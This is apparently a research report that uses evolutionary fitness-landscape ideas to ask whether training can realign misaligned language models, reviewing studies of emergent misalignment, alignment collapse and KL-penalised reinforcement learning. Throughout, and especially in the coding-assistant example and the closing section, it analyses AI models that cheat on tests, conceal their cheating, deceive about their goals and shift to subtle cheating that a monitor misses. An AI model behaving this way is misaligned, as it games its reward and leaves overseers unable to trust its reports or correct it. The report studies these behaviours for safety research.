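At a level point, the ground can curve up or down in each independent direction, and the point is a peak only if the ground curves down in all of them. If up and down were equally likely in each direction, regardless of the others, a level point would be a peak one time in four with two directions and about one time in 10<sup>30</sup> with a hundred. With billions of weights, a level point would almost never be a peak. This is a modern form of the objection Fisher raised against Wright.

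The coin flips are a simplification, because the directions are not independent and training does not stop at random places. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues examined level points in small networks and found that the worse the score, the larger the share of directions that still led up, with few left at points with good scores. We should therefore expect training to get past most low-scoring level points and slow down near the top. This would help align a misaligned model only if the models with the best scores are aligned.

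Even finished language models are probably not at exact peaks. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier measurements of curvature that suggest some directions still lead up, and notes that further fine-tuning keeps improving these models. It also explains that random changes fail to reveal these directions because there are so few of them among billions that a random change is almost at right angles to them all.

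An experiment in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* fits this explanation. In a digit-recognition network with about 10,000 weights, roughly half of all random changes helped before training, but none did once the network had reached its optimum. A population that relied on random mutation would be stuck there, but calculating the gradient might still reveal a way to improve. This is probably the most important difference between evolution and training for our question.

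The advantage shrinks when developers train only a low-rank adapter. Freezing most of the weights removes most of the possible ways up, so a model could be stuck with an adapter when full fine-tuning would still improve it. But even a rank-1 adapter has far more directions to move in than the gene landscapes that Li and Zhang analysed. Progress may also almost stop for a long time near a saddle point, where the slope is very gentle, before the model starts improving again.

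### Looking for a path between two models

Researchers can test whether a valley separates two trained networks by blending their weights. If A and B are the two sets of weights, the points on the straight line between them are

(1 − t)A + tB,

with t running from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5, for example, each weight is the average of its values in the two networks. The researchers test the blended network at several points and compare its score with what they would expect from a steady change between the two ends. The largest shortfall is the *barrier*. If both networks answer 90% of questions correctly and the worst blend answers 40%, the barrier is 50 percentage points.

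Two networks may be on the same peak even if there is a barrier on the straight line between them. Suppose that B is a copy of A in which two units have swapped places along with all their connections. Both networks behave identically, but their average mixes two unrelated units and may work badly. A curved path may also avoid the barrier. In 2018 Timur Garipov and colleagues put a bend in the line and trained its position so that networks along the whole path scored well. They found high paths between image classifiers that had seemed to be on separate peaks. Researchers call this *mode connectivity*.

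Training would not necessarily follow a high path, because the path may be level and an accessible path has to rise at every step.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues studied networks that give the same answers for different reasons. They marked pictures with artificial cues that gave away the correct label, so that some classifiers relied on the cue and others on the object. Curved high paths could join the two kinds of classifier, but straight ones did not. They concluded that two networks with no straight high path between them rely on different mechanisms. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning could leave a network relying on the misleading cue.

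So a clear straight path between a misaligned model and its realigned version would mean that training had no valley to cross, but it might also mean that the realigned model still works in much the same way as before, with only its visible answers changed. Lubana and colleagues studied image classifiers, though, and a disposition such as deceptiveness is much harder to isolate than an artificial cue in a picture.

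For language models, Hoy and colleagues tested blends along the straight line between their two versions of Qwen3-4B. They found no significant barrier, and some blends outperformed both versions. But both versions started from the same model and learned the same tasks. GRPO had also barely changed the weights of one version, so the line from the other runs almost straight back to the starting model. The researchers tested only three blends and measured only accuracy on the trained tasks, so the result has little bearing on models with different dispositions.

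### The basins around language models

Chen and colleagues studied the area around a single model instead. They chose a random direction, moved all the weights further along it in steps, and tested the model at each distance on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusal of harmful requests. They scored each answer as right or wrong, or as safe or unsafe.

Small changes to the weights had almost no effect on the model's scores. Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, kept a perfect safety score until the typical change per weight reached 0.001. Its scores of 84% in mathematics and 76% in general knowledge held steady up to 0.0015. With larger changes, its abilities collapsed. Its programming score fell from 88% to 80% at a change of 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a *basin* because they plot the loss, where lower is better.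 In this report higher is better, so the same region is a plateau with steep sides.

The plateau grows with the size of the model. Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights had hardly any plateau, while the 32-billion version's was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's. Larger models can therefore tolerate more random change without losing what they have learned. The same robustness might protect a bad disposition as well as a good one, but the experiments did not test this.

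Going past the edge in a random direction gives a broken model, so the edge is not the kind of valley that worried Wright, which has a better peak on the other side. Good models do exist much further away. The edge of the basin around Qwen2.5-7B is at a distance of about 251, measured across all the weights, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model trained for mathematics, is about 1,821 away. The researchers did not look for a high path between the two models.

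The flat top also depends partly on how the tests are scored. If a model gives a correct answer a lower probability but still chooses it, its test score doesn't change. When Chen and colleagues measured probabilities instead, the landscape was smooth and had no flat region. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation both work with probabilities, so they can still find a slope where test scores are flat.

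Some directions are far more damaging than random ones, and in the worst direction the researchers found, every ability collapsed after a very short distance. Fine-tuning directions usually fall between these extremes. Moving Qwen2.5-7B in the direction set by ten steps of training on harmful requests quickly destroyed its refusals but left its other abilities intact. The direction of training on insecure code, the usual way to produce emergent misalignment, was similarly selective. The model stayed safe over a much shorter distance than in the direction of training on secure code, while its general knowledge held up about equally well in both.

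Fine-tuning also moves the weights only a tiny distance. One run on harmful requests moved them by only 0.07, and a run on ordinary instructions by about 3, compared with 251 to the edge of the basin. A model can apparently change from safe to unsafe without going near the region where its abilities collapse. If so, it need not cross that region to become safe again. This makes a deep valley between the two states less likely, but a shallow one could still lower the training score just enough to stop gradient descent.

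Chen and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any fine-tuning can damage a model with a wide basin, but the limit applies to a version of the model with random noise added to its weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, the guarantee is useful only up to a distance of about 0.01, and even the shortest of these runs went farther than that. Ordinary fine-tuning usually does less damage than the limit allows, but the proof does not guarantee this.

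### How harmless training can make a model less safe

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that one pass through a set of ordinary instructions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. This is surprising if safety depends on a small number of directions in a huge space. With 100 such directions and a billion weights, a random update would have only about a ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

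Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain the damage by the curvature of the path that training takes. They show that safety must decline early in training if three conditions hold:

- Safety depends mainly on a few directions in which even small changes do a lot of damage.
- The new training starts out almost at right angles to those directions.
- The landscape of the new task bends the path towards them.

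A car can set off parallel to a cliff and still go over the edge if the road curves. In the same way, checking only the first step of training can give a false sense of safety. If g is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move, then after a short time t the weights have moved by approximately

−tg + ½t²Hg.

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second can have one that grows with the square of time. Near a peak, the damage grows with the square of the distance moved in those directions, and therefore with the fourth power of time. Training for twice as long does 16 times the damage, and ten times as long does 10,000 times, so a smooth process can look like a sudden collapse.

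The proof assumes smooth landscapes and small changes. For simplicity, it also assumes that the model behaves ideally before fine-tuning, although Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions are enough. Under these assumptions the decline is unavoidable, but whether a particular model and dataset meet the third condition is an empirical question.

The experiments support only part of the explanation. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had an AI judge rate their responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. After full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B's rating rose from 1.24 to 3.42, while Llama-3.2-3B's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. The researchers confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. In full fine-tuning, datasets that moved the weights further in those directions generally did more harm,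 with one exception, but this pattern did not hold for low-rank adapters.

Springer and colleagues did not measure the bending, because the calculation required too much computation, and their experiments did not test whether damage grows with the fourth power of time. They nevertheless describe the decline in alignment as unavoidable, which is a stronger claim than their results support. For example, training the Llama model on the mathematics problems with a low-rank adapter left it at 1.10, practically unchanged.

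Their theory describes a different problem from Wright's. The score keeps rising during training on mathematics problems, so training is not stuck, but safety falls because the score does not measure it. The theory's mathematics also applies to any sharply defined behaviour, good or bad, so unrelated training might wear away a misaligned disposition in the same way. That would not make the model aligned, because losing one behaviour does not determine which one replaces it. A more practical implication is that later training on harmless tasks could undo a successful realignment.

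### Measuring the valley between misaligned and realigned models

None of these studies measured a barrier between a misaligned model and its realigned version. Chen and colleagues came closest with their insecure-code test, but they moved an aligned model towards misalignment and had no realigned model for comparison. Measuring the barrier would take fairly little compute. A researcher would blend the two models' weights in a few dozen different proportions and, for each blend, record the training score used for the realignment and the results of a broad test of misaligned behaviour.

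If the training score rose all the way along the line, at least one uphill route would exist. Training did reach the realigned model, so a dip would show only that its route was not straight. But by Lubana and colleagues' reasoning, a dip would suggest that the realigned model works differently from the misaligned one and has not just learned to give better answers. The same test could compare the realigned model with the original one from before the bad training.

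A more revealing experiment would compare a model whose realignment had stalled with an aligned model of the same origin. If the aligned model had a lower training score, the problem would be the score. If the two scores were equal and a level path joined the models, the stalled model would be on a plateau. Training would face the problem that Wright described only if the aligned model scored higher and the score dipped along every path to it. Researchers could not confirm that every path dipped, because they cannot check them all in billions of dimensions. They could only say that they had searched many curved paths and found none that avoided a dip.

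## Do the parts of a misaligned disposition have to change together?

Training can get stuck when alignment requires two changes and either one alone lowers the training score. This could be true of a model's bad goals and its habit of hiding them. Several studies suggest that the parts of broad misalignment tend to change together, which might make it easier to undo, but others have found that the parts can change separately.

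### An example with two traits

Suppose developers fine-tune a coding assistant on users' ratings. The assistant's goal may be bad (make the tests pass, by cheating if necessary) or good (fix the user's program). It may also either disclose or conceal what it did. The scores in this table are hypothetical.

| Goal | Openness | What the user sees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Conceals | All the tests pass, and nothing looks wrong | 0.9 |
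| Good | Conceals | The program is better, but some tests fail without explanation | 0.7 |
| Bad | Open | The assistant admits that it cheated | 0.2 |
| Good | Open | The program is better, and the assistant explains what still fails | 1.0 |

An assistant that cheats and hides it scores 0.9. Giving it a better goal alone lowers the score to 0.7, and making it open about its behavior alone lowers the score to 0.2, but making both changes raises the score to 1.0. This is reciprocal sign epistasis, with traits in place of genes.

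Real traits vary by degree. Let x be the share of answers in which the assistant pursues the good goal, and y the share in which it is open. If the two vary independently from one answer to the next, the average score is

f = 0.9 − 0.2x − 0.7y + xy.

At the misaligned corner, x and y are both 0. If both rise to 0.01, the two middle terms together subtract 0.009 and the last term adds only 0.0001. The corner is therefore a local peak, and gradient descent would stay there, as in the example with two dials.

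To see how deep the valley is, we can rewrite the formula as

f = 0.76 + (x − 0.7)(y − 0.2).

Both brackets are negative at the misaligned corner and positive at the aligned one. Any gradual route between the corners must therefore take at least one bracket through zero, where the score is 0.76, so every such route falls at least that far. The best route crosses the pass at x = 0.7 and y = 0.2 and falls no further, so the valley is 0.14 deep.

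Where the assistant starts matters more than how well it scores there. Suppose training changes each trait at a rate proportional to the slope of the score with respect to that trait. The assistant then reaches the aligned corner if x + y, the share of its answers with the good goal plus the share that are open, starts above 0.9, and the misaligned corner if the sum starts below 0.9. An assistant that has the good goal in half its answers and is open in half of them scores only 0.70 but can climb to 1.0, whereas the fully misaligned one scores 0.9 and cannot climb.

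Now suppose users score an honest admission of cheating at 0.95 instead of 0.2. Openness alone then raises the score from 0.9 to 0.95, and adding a better goal raises it to 1.0, so the valley is gone. This works only if an admission scores between 0.9 and 1.0. Below that range, admitting to cheating would still lower the assistant's score, and above it, the best strategy would be to cheat and confess.

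The example also leaves out every other trait, and one of them might allow cheating and secrecy to change separately. If other training made the assistant skilled enough to pass all the tests honestly, giving up cheating might not lower its scores, even while it was still secretive.

### When a single switch removes the valley

The valley depends on goal and openness varying independently. Suppose instead that every answer is either bad and concealed or good and open, and let z be the share of good and open answers. The average score is then 0.9 + 0.1z, which rises as z increases. The four scores in the table are the same as before, but there is no valley because the traits always change together.

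A single internal control would not guarantee this. If it made good goals and openness more common at the same rate, but still independently of each other, x and y would both equal z, and the score would fall to about 0.70 before recovering. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025) explains a similar condition in biology, where a landscape has only one peak if each gene adds separately to one underlying trait and fitness always rises with that trait. So we need to know both whether misalignment lies along a single direction in the model and whether the score rises all the way along it.

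### Evidence for a single direction

When a model processes text, its units produce long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers treat each list as a point in space, so a lasting change in the model's behaviour may appear as a shift of these points in some direction.

The simplest evidence, which Domingues and colleagues cite, is that a rank-1 adapter is enough to cause broad misalignment, even though it can shift the output of a weight matrix only along one line.

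Models trained on different bad data also seem to change in similar ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. Their activations shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the directions are identical. The similarity for comparable random adapters was 0.11.

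A model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves well may be harder to produce than one that behaves badly in general, as Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, training reaches general misalignment more efficiently, and the result is more stable. If the parts of misalignment are hard to separate when training introduces them, they may also change together when training removes them.

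Behavioural tests show a similar pattern. In Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, one common factor accounted for 77.5% of the variation left after they removed differences between datasets. They estimated that their eight kinds of misbehaviour amounted to 1.63 independent dimensions, compared with about 7.4 when they shuffled the data. However, much of this variation is between eight starting models, some of which are much easier to corrupt than others. An easily corrupted model could get worse in every respect even if each behaviour had its own cause.

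### Why one direction is probably too simple

The rank-1 result may partly reflect the adapter's limited capacity. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different sizes. They measured the share of all its answers to unrelated questions that were both coherent and misaligned.

| Training method | Misaligned answers |
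|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 1 | 10.4% |
| Adapter of rank 8 | 7.4% |
| Adapter of rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Adapter of rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% |

Drake and Eberstadt think that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead draws on a malicious character that the model can already represent. A larger adapter, in their view, can learn the skill without the character. This pattern does not hold generally. Versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion weights showed little misalignment at any rank, and full fine-tuning of the 32-billion version on bad medical advice gave a rate of about 22%. Still, the results show that a rank-1 adapter can produce broad misalignment where a less restricted method would not.

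The directions may also be less alike than they appear. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated shifts look similar. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this when they compared models trained on code, medical, financial and sports data. The similarity between code and medicine was 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. When they repeated the insecure-code training with different random seeds, the similarity was between 0.75 and 0.84. The correction lowered the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The figure of 0.90 came from a smaller model and a different method, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest a family of related directions.

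Removing misaligned directions from a misaligned model has only partly restored it, although full recovery would be expected if those directions alone controlled misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the misaligned direction from the activations of their medical model, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%. In the 14-billion-weight model, removing a few directions after the model was misaligned eliminated only 36% of its misalignment, whereas removing them throughout the bad training had prevented all of it. The remaining misalignment may depend on other parts of the model, or removing directions after training may be a weaker intervention than removing them during it.

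Researchers also disagree about what the direction represents. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) found that a model trained on insecure code assigned a violent wish about the same probability as the base model did, while the version trained to follow instructions assigned it a much lower one. He concluded that training on insecure code wears away earlier alignment training. Drake and Eberstadt measured this drift back towards the base model separately from movement towards the malicious character, and found that the two directions were almost at right angles. Training on secure code caused just as much drift but little misalignment. If both accounts are partly right, realignment may have to repair both kinds of change. Rao and colleagues see only limited evidence of any stable internal signature.

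### Goals and openness can come apart

Deception fits the common pattern poorly in Domingues and colleagues' data. It dominated the second-largest factor, which accounted for 9.8% of the variation. In one model, Gemma-4-31B, the average deception rate rose from about 70% to 83%, while no other misbehaviour rose by more than seven percentage points. This matters for the example because concealment is a form of deception.

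A more direct test is to compare how a model behaves with how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six bad datasets. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. Models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time, while those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when they sampled ten answers to each test question, the security and legal models gave at least one harmful answer to more than 90% of the questions, about as often as the models that chose the misaligned description.

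In a preliminary analysis, the internal directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description were almost at right angles in every model, which suggests that they are separate traits. However, a false self-description is not necessarily concealment. The insecure-code model recognised 97% of its harmless answers as its own but only 14% of its harmful ones, so it may have been mistaken about itself rather than hiding anything.

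A model's behavior and its self-ratings can also recover to different degrees. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers and then on correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second round lowered the average harmfulness of the models' answers from 0.71 to 0.43. The models' ratings of their own misalignment fell much further, from 0.62 to 0.14. Some of the gap may come from how harmfulness was measured, because the score used only the worst of ten answers. But the gap was mainly in the two smaller models, which described themselves as mostly aligned while still giving many harmful answers.

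Openness can also change while the goal stays the same. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li (2025) trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. When Li then instructed the models to pursue a hidden objective, they usually confessed to it under questioning, whereas the original model lied.

In the example, a model that behaves badly and says so is at the lowest corner, with a score of 0.2. It can raise its score to 1.0 by changing its goal or to 0.9 by learning to conceal that goal. Realigning such a model would therefore not test whether training can move a model off the misaligned peak.

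### Learning the task before becoming misaligned

A narrow skill and the broad misalignment that comes with it can also appear at different times. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* trained open models on insecure code for 40 steps and tested them regularly. For each run that ended in misalignment, it identified the last test at which the model was not significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. By then, the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point after 8 steps, having learned 93% of the task in one run and all of it in another. Qwen3-235B had learned 97% in one run but only 75% in the other.

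The separation may be less clean than these figures suggest, because a real change can be too small to show up as a significant difference. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the first training step on insecure code made misaligned answers more likely. A first step on the same code labelled as teaching material did too, but slightly less. The difference was only about 7% of the effect that both versions shared, so a test of the model's answers would probably miss it.

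Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. Misalignment could still begin late in training, because the loss can keep falling after a model has practically mastered a task. If it does begin late, a model can learn the skill without becoming misaligned, but training that continues long enough may still produce both.

Misalignment also spreads unevenly. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment between test questions from the model's activations before the bad training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that, in an artificial dataset, misalignment spread less between subjects when the original model had learned the task poorly. This may be because a model handles a well-learned task the same way across subjects, so a change in one subject affects the others. How tightly the parts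 of a disposition are connected may therefore depend on how well the model learned them.

### What happens when researchers add separate changes

Developers might train one adapter to improve a model's goals and another to make it more open, hoping to add the two together. Similarly, researchers who merge models subtract the original weights from each fine-tuned model to get its weight change, then add several of these changes to the original. The merged model is often worse than the separate models, a problem called *interference*.

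Interference between tasks happens partly because training for one task does not control how the new weights affect other tasks. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) shows that the weight change for one task can substantially alter how a model represents the inputs of another. The damage is often reversible. *Model Merging* (2026) describes methods that remove conflicting parts of the weight changes, and cites evidence that interference hides what the models learned without destroying it.

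Some measures of interference would miss the problem that matters here. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much the weight changes disagree. By this measure, two identical changes don't interfere, even if both make the model worse. Two changes could also point in different directions and still work well together.

One result concerns misalignment itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that adding together four adapters, trained on different kinds of bad data, raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.6 units, although three of the four had each raised it by more alone. If the researchers added the adapters at full strength, at least one that raised this measure alone must have lowered it in combination with others, which would be sign epistasis between weight changes. Joint training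 on all four kinds of data raised the measure by 128.2, so training found a combination with a larger effect than addition did. But harmless data from four subjects also raised it by 115.2, so most of the effect is not specific to misalignment.

These results make it plausible that separately trained changes to goals and openness would interact, but we can't tell from them whether the interaction would create a valley. It would do so only if each change lowered the training score on its own and raised it once the other was present.

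### How to look for reciprocal sign epistasis

The most direct experiment would start with a misaligned model that hides its behaviour and scores well. Researchers would make three variants, one with a better goal, one that is more open and one with both changes, and measure the same training score for all four models. They could then use the test that biologists apply to pairs of mutations, which *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) sets out formally. For each change, they would multiply its effect on the score when made alone by its effect when the other change is already present. A negative product means the effect has changed sign, and if both products are negative, the changes show reciprocal sign epistasis.

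In the example, the better goal changes the score by −0.2 alone and by +0.8 in an open model, so the product of the two effects is −0.16. Openness changes the score by −0.7 alone and by +0.3 in a model with a good goal, so its product is −0.21. If an admission scores 0.95, openness alone changes the score by +0.05 and its product becomes 0.05 × 0.3 = +0.015, so only the goal's effect still changes sign.

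The hard part is changing one trait without the other. Researchers would need to check the goal through behaviour in situations where the model has no reason to expect monitoring, because self-reports could change with the model's openness even if its goal stayed the same. They would also need several training runs to separate a real interaction from noise, and random weight changes of the same size to separate it from general damage. They should create the combined version in two ways, by adding the adapters and by training on both traits together. If only the version made by adding adapters scored badly, the cause would probably be interference from merging.

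If both products were negative, researchers could apply the two adapters together at different strengths and score each combination. Ten strengths for each adapter would take 100 evaluations and show how deep the valley is along those two directions. Training could still avoid the valley by moving in other directions.

A simpler preliminary test would need no new models. Researchers could write four answers to each of several hundred prompts, one for each combination of goal and openness, and have the reward model score them. If honest admissions of bad behaviour scored far below successful concealment, one condition for a valley would be met. But a model could encounter that valley during training only if its goals and openness changed separately, and only the experiment with four models could show whether they do.

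## How far can feedback move a model from its starting behaviour?

The coding assistant faced a valley because its goal and its openness varied independently. If training could instead set the probability of each of the four kinds of answer directly, it could move probability from bad, concealed answers (which score 0.9) to good, open ones (which score 1.0), and the average score would rise all the way. For any set of answers and any score, moving probability to the best-scoring answers raises the average in the same way. If feedback fails to bring out the best-scoring behaviour, either the weights do not allow such a direct shift, or the model produces the better answers too rarely for training to find them. If the score favours the wrong answers, training can reach the best-scoring behaviour and still leave the model misaligned.

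Developers also usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, and we can calculate how far it can move under that penalty.

### Reward minus a penalty

For a given prompt, let q(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximise is

J = Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the new model answers exactly as the reference model does, and it grows as the two move apart. The number b sets the price of moving away. The best choice of p is

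p*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/b). To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into J. The terms with q cancel, which leaves

J = b log Z − b Σ p(y) log[p(y)/p*(y)].

Only the second term depends on p. Its sum is the divergence between p and p*, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so p* is the only peak. The divergence keeps shrinking along the straight line from any p to p*, so an uphill path exists from every starting point.

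The formula has the same form as the equation for natural selection, in which a variant's share of the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. Here exp(r/b) takes the place of fitness. But training cannot adjust each answer separately, because a change to the model's weights affects many answers at once. The valleys described in earlier sections can therefore still occur, even though the landscape of behaviours has only one peak.

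### What repeated rounds can do

Suppose that an answer is either bad or good, and let D be the reward for a good answer minus the reward for a bad one. Dividing the formula for bad answers by the one for good answers removes Z:

new odds of bad to good = old odds × exp(−D/b).

If a model gives 99 bad answers for every good one, with D = 1 and b = 0.5, one round multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(−2), or about 0.135. The odds fall from 99:1 to about 13:1, so 93% of the answers are still bad. Repeating the round with the same reference model changes nothing, because the model is already at the peak. But if the developers make the newly trained model the reference each time, the penalty starts again from zero and the odds keep falling.

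| Rounds | Bad answers, same reference | Bad answers, reference reset each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 2 | 93% | 64% |
| 3 | 93% | 20% |
| 4 | 93% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 93% | 0.45% |

Five rounds with resets multiply the odds by exp(−10), the same factor as a single round with b = 0.1. Resetting is therefore a gradual way of lowering the penalty, and any behaviour it can reach could also be reached with a weaker penalty and no resets.

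By this arithmetic, even a model that gives one good answer in a million would give good answers half the time after about seven rounds with resets.

The same arithmetic applies when the score is wrong. If D is −1, a model that starts with 1% bad answers reaches more than 99% after five rounds with resets. With a fixed reference, it would stop at about 7%. The penalty also protects abilities and good habits that the score does not measure, and each reset weakens that protection.

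### Why learning can start so slowly

The table assumes that every round reaches its peak, which may take a very long time. Suppose that a single adjustable number θ controls the probability p of a good answer, with p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>). Leaving the penalty aside, the average reward rises with θ at the rate

D × p(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this is 0.25 D. When only one answer in 10,000 is good, it is about 0.0001 D, so learning is 2,500 times slower. The peak may be within reach by a path that climbs all the way, but the start of that path is almost flat. Gradient ascent takes about 93 times as long to reach an even split from one in 10,000 as from one in 100. In the calculation with resets, the same difference in rarity only doubles the number of rounds.

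In 2023 Noam Razin and colleagues proved a more general version of this for reward-based fine-tuning. If the model's answers to a prompt all earn nearly the same reward, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, even if that reward is low. They found these near-zero gradients in existing benchmarks as well as artificial tests. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning beforehand helped, even when it used only 1% of the prompts.

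In a 2025 follow-up, Razin and colleagues found that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a model slowly if it gives all the answers similar scores. If good answers score 0.51 and bad ones 0.50, the ranking is perfect but D is only 0.01. A less accurate reward model that spreads its scores more widely may train the model faster.

Some methods partly correct for this. GRPO compares the rewards of the answers sampled for each prompt and divides the differences by their spread. In the example with two options, this replaces p(1 − p) with its square root. Learning when the good answer has a probability of one in 10,000 is then 50 times slower than at an even split, instead of 2,500 times slower. But the correction only works if a group of samples contains both kinds of answer. At that probability, with eight samples per prompt, fewer than one group in a thousand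 would include a good answer.

### Answers that the model never tries

Training estimates the gradient from answers the model gives. If one answer in 10,000 is good, a batch of 1,000 contains no good answer about 90% of the time, and ten such batches in a row contain none 37% of the time. Evolving populations have a similar wait for a helpful mutation. Training on a batch with no good answers can still change the model, by making the higher-scoring bad answers more likely.

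Soubki and colleagues show the extreme case in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A trait that was not itself rewarded spread when higher-reward answers had more of it. But if no answer had the trait at the start, it could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward. A real language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit depends on how many samples developers can draw.

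*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends this point from answers to motivations, meaning the high-level internal features that shape what a model writes. A model could produce many good answers but none for a good reason, and the reward would then have no good motivation to strengthen.

The starting mix matters even when a good answer and a bad one earn the same reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls one such effect "rich-get-richer dynamics". For example, suppose that 89% of a model's answers fail, 10% cheat successfully and 1% solve the problem honestly, and that the grader gives both kinds of success a reward of 1. The penalised optimum would keep the ratio of cheating to honesty at 10 to 1, because it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Gradient ascent without a penalty strengthens each kind of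 success in proportion to how often the model produces it. If each kind of answer has its own adjustable number, cheats outnumber honest solutions by about 250 to 1 by the time 99% of answers succeed.

A shortage of good answers to reward is unlikely to be the main obstacle for models that researchers have made misaligned by training them on a narrow set of bad data. GPT-4o still gave mostly aligned answers after training on insecure code, so ordinary sampling would turn up plenty to reward. The problem is more serious for a model that has almost entirely lost some good behaviour, or one that behaves well in training for the wrong reasons.

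### Can training go beyond what the model could already do?

Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether reward-based training teaches a model anything new or only makes some of its existing answers more common. Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with their reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had many attempts.

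A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 50% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises its success rate on A to 95% but lowers its rate on B to 0.01%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26% to about 48%. But in 200 attempts at B, the base model would almost certainly succeed at least once, while the trained model would have only a 2% chance of doing so.

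Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA soon reported a different outcome. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model that they regularly reset. On many tasks the trained model beat the starting model at every number of attempts they tested, and it solved some problems that the starting model never solved. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest.

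Some of the disagreement is about what "could already do" means. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The starting model would find it about once in a billion attempts. Training can make the first step common, then the second and then the third, if each step earns some reward by itself. But if only the complete solution earns a reward, the model will practically never receive one to learn from.

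An experiment by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue in December 2025 supports this view. They trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning extended the models' abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for them. It transferred a skill to a new kind of context only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context.

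So the starting model does not set a fixed limit. As in evolution, how far training gets depends on whether the score rewards the intermediate steps. For alignment, a disposition the model almost never shows may still be reachable, provided that partial improvements score better than none.

### When the score prefers the worse answer

A model can also reach the highest score on a measure of the wrong thing. This usually happens through *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend, for instance by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program.

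One remedy is an automated monitor that spots cheating and takes away the reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor which works early in training may later stop noticing the cheating. The formula for the penalised optimum shows why. Suppose a model works honestly 90% of the time, cheats obviously 9.9% of the time and cheats subtly 0.1% of the time. Cheating receives a reward of 1, honest work receives 0.6 because it passes only some of the tests, and b is 0.05.

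| | Honest | Obvious cheating | Subtle cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| One round, no monitor | 0.3% | 98.7% | 1.0% |
| One round, monitor removes the reward for obvious cheating | 23% | almost 0% | 77% |
| Second round with the monitor, reference reset | 0.01% | almost 0% | 99.99% |

After the second round, the monitor finds practically nothing and the model cheats almost every time.

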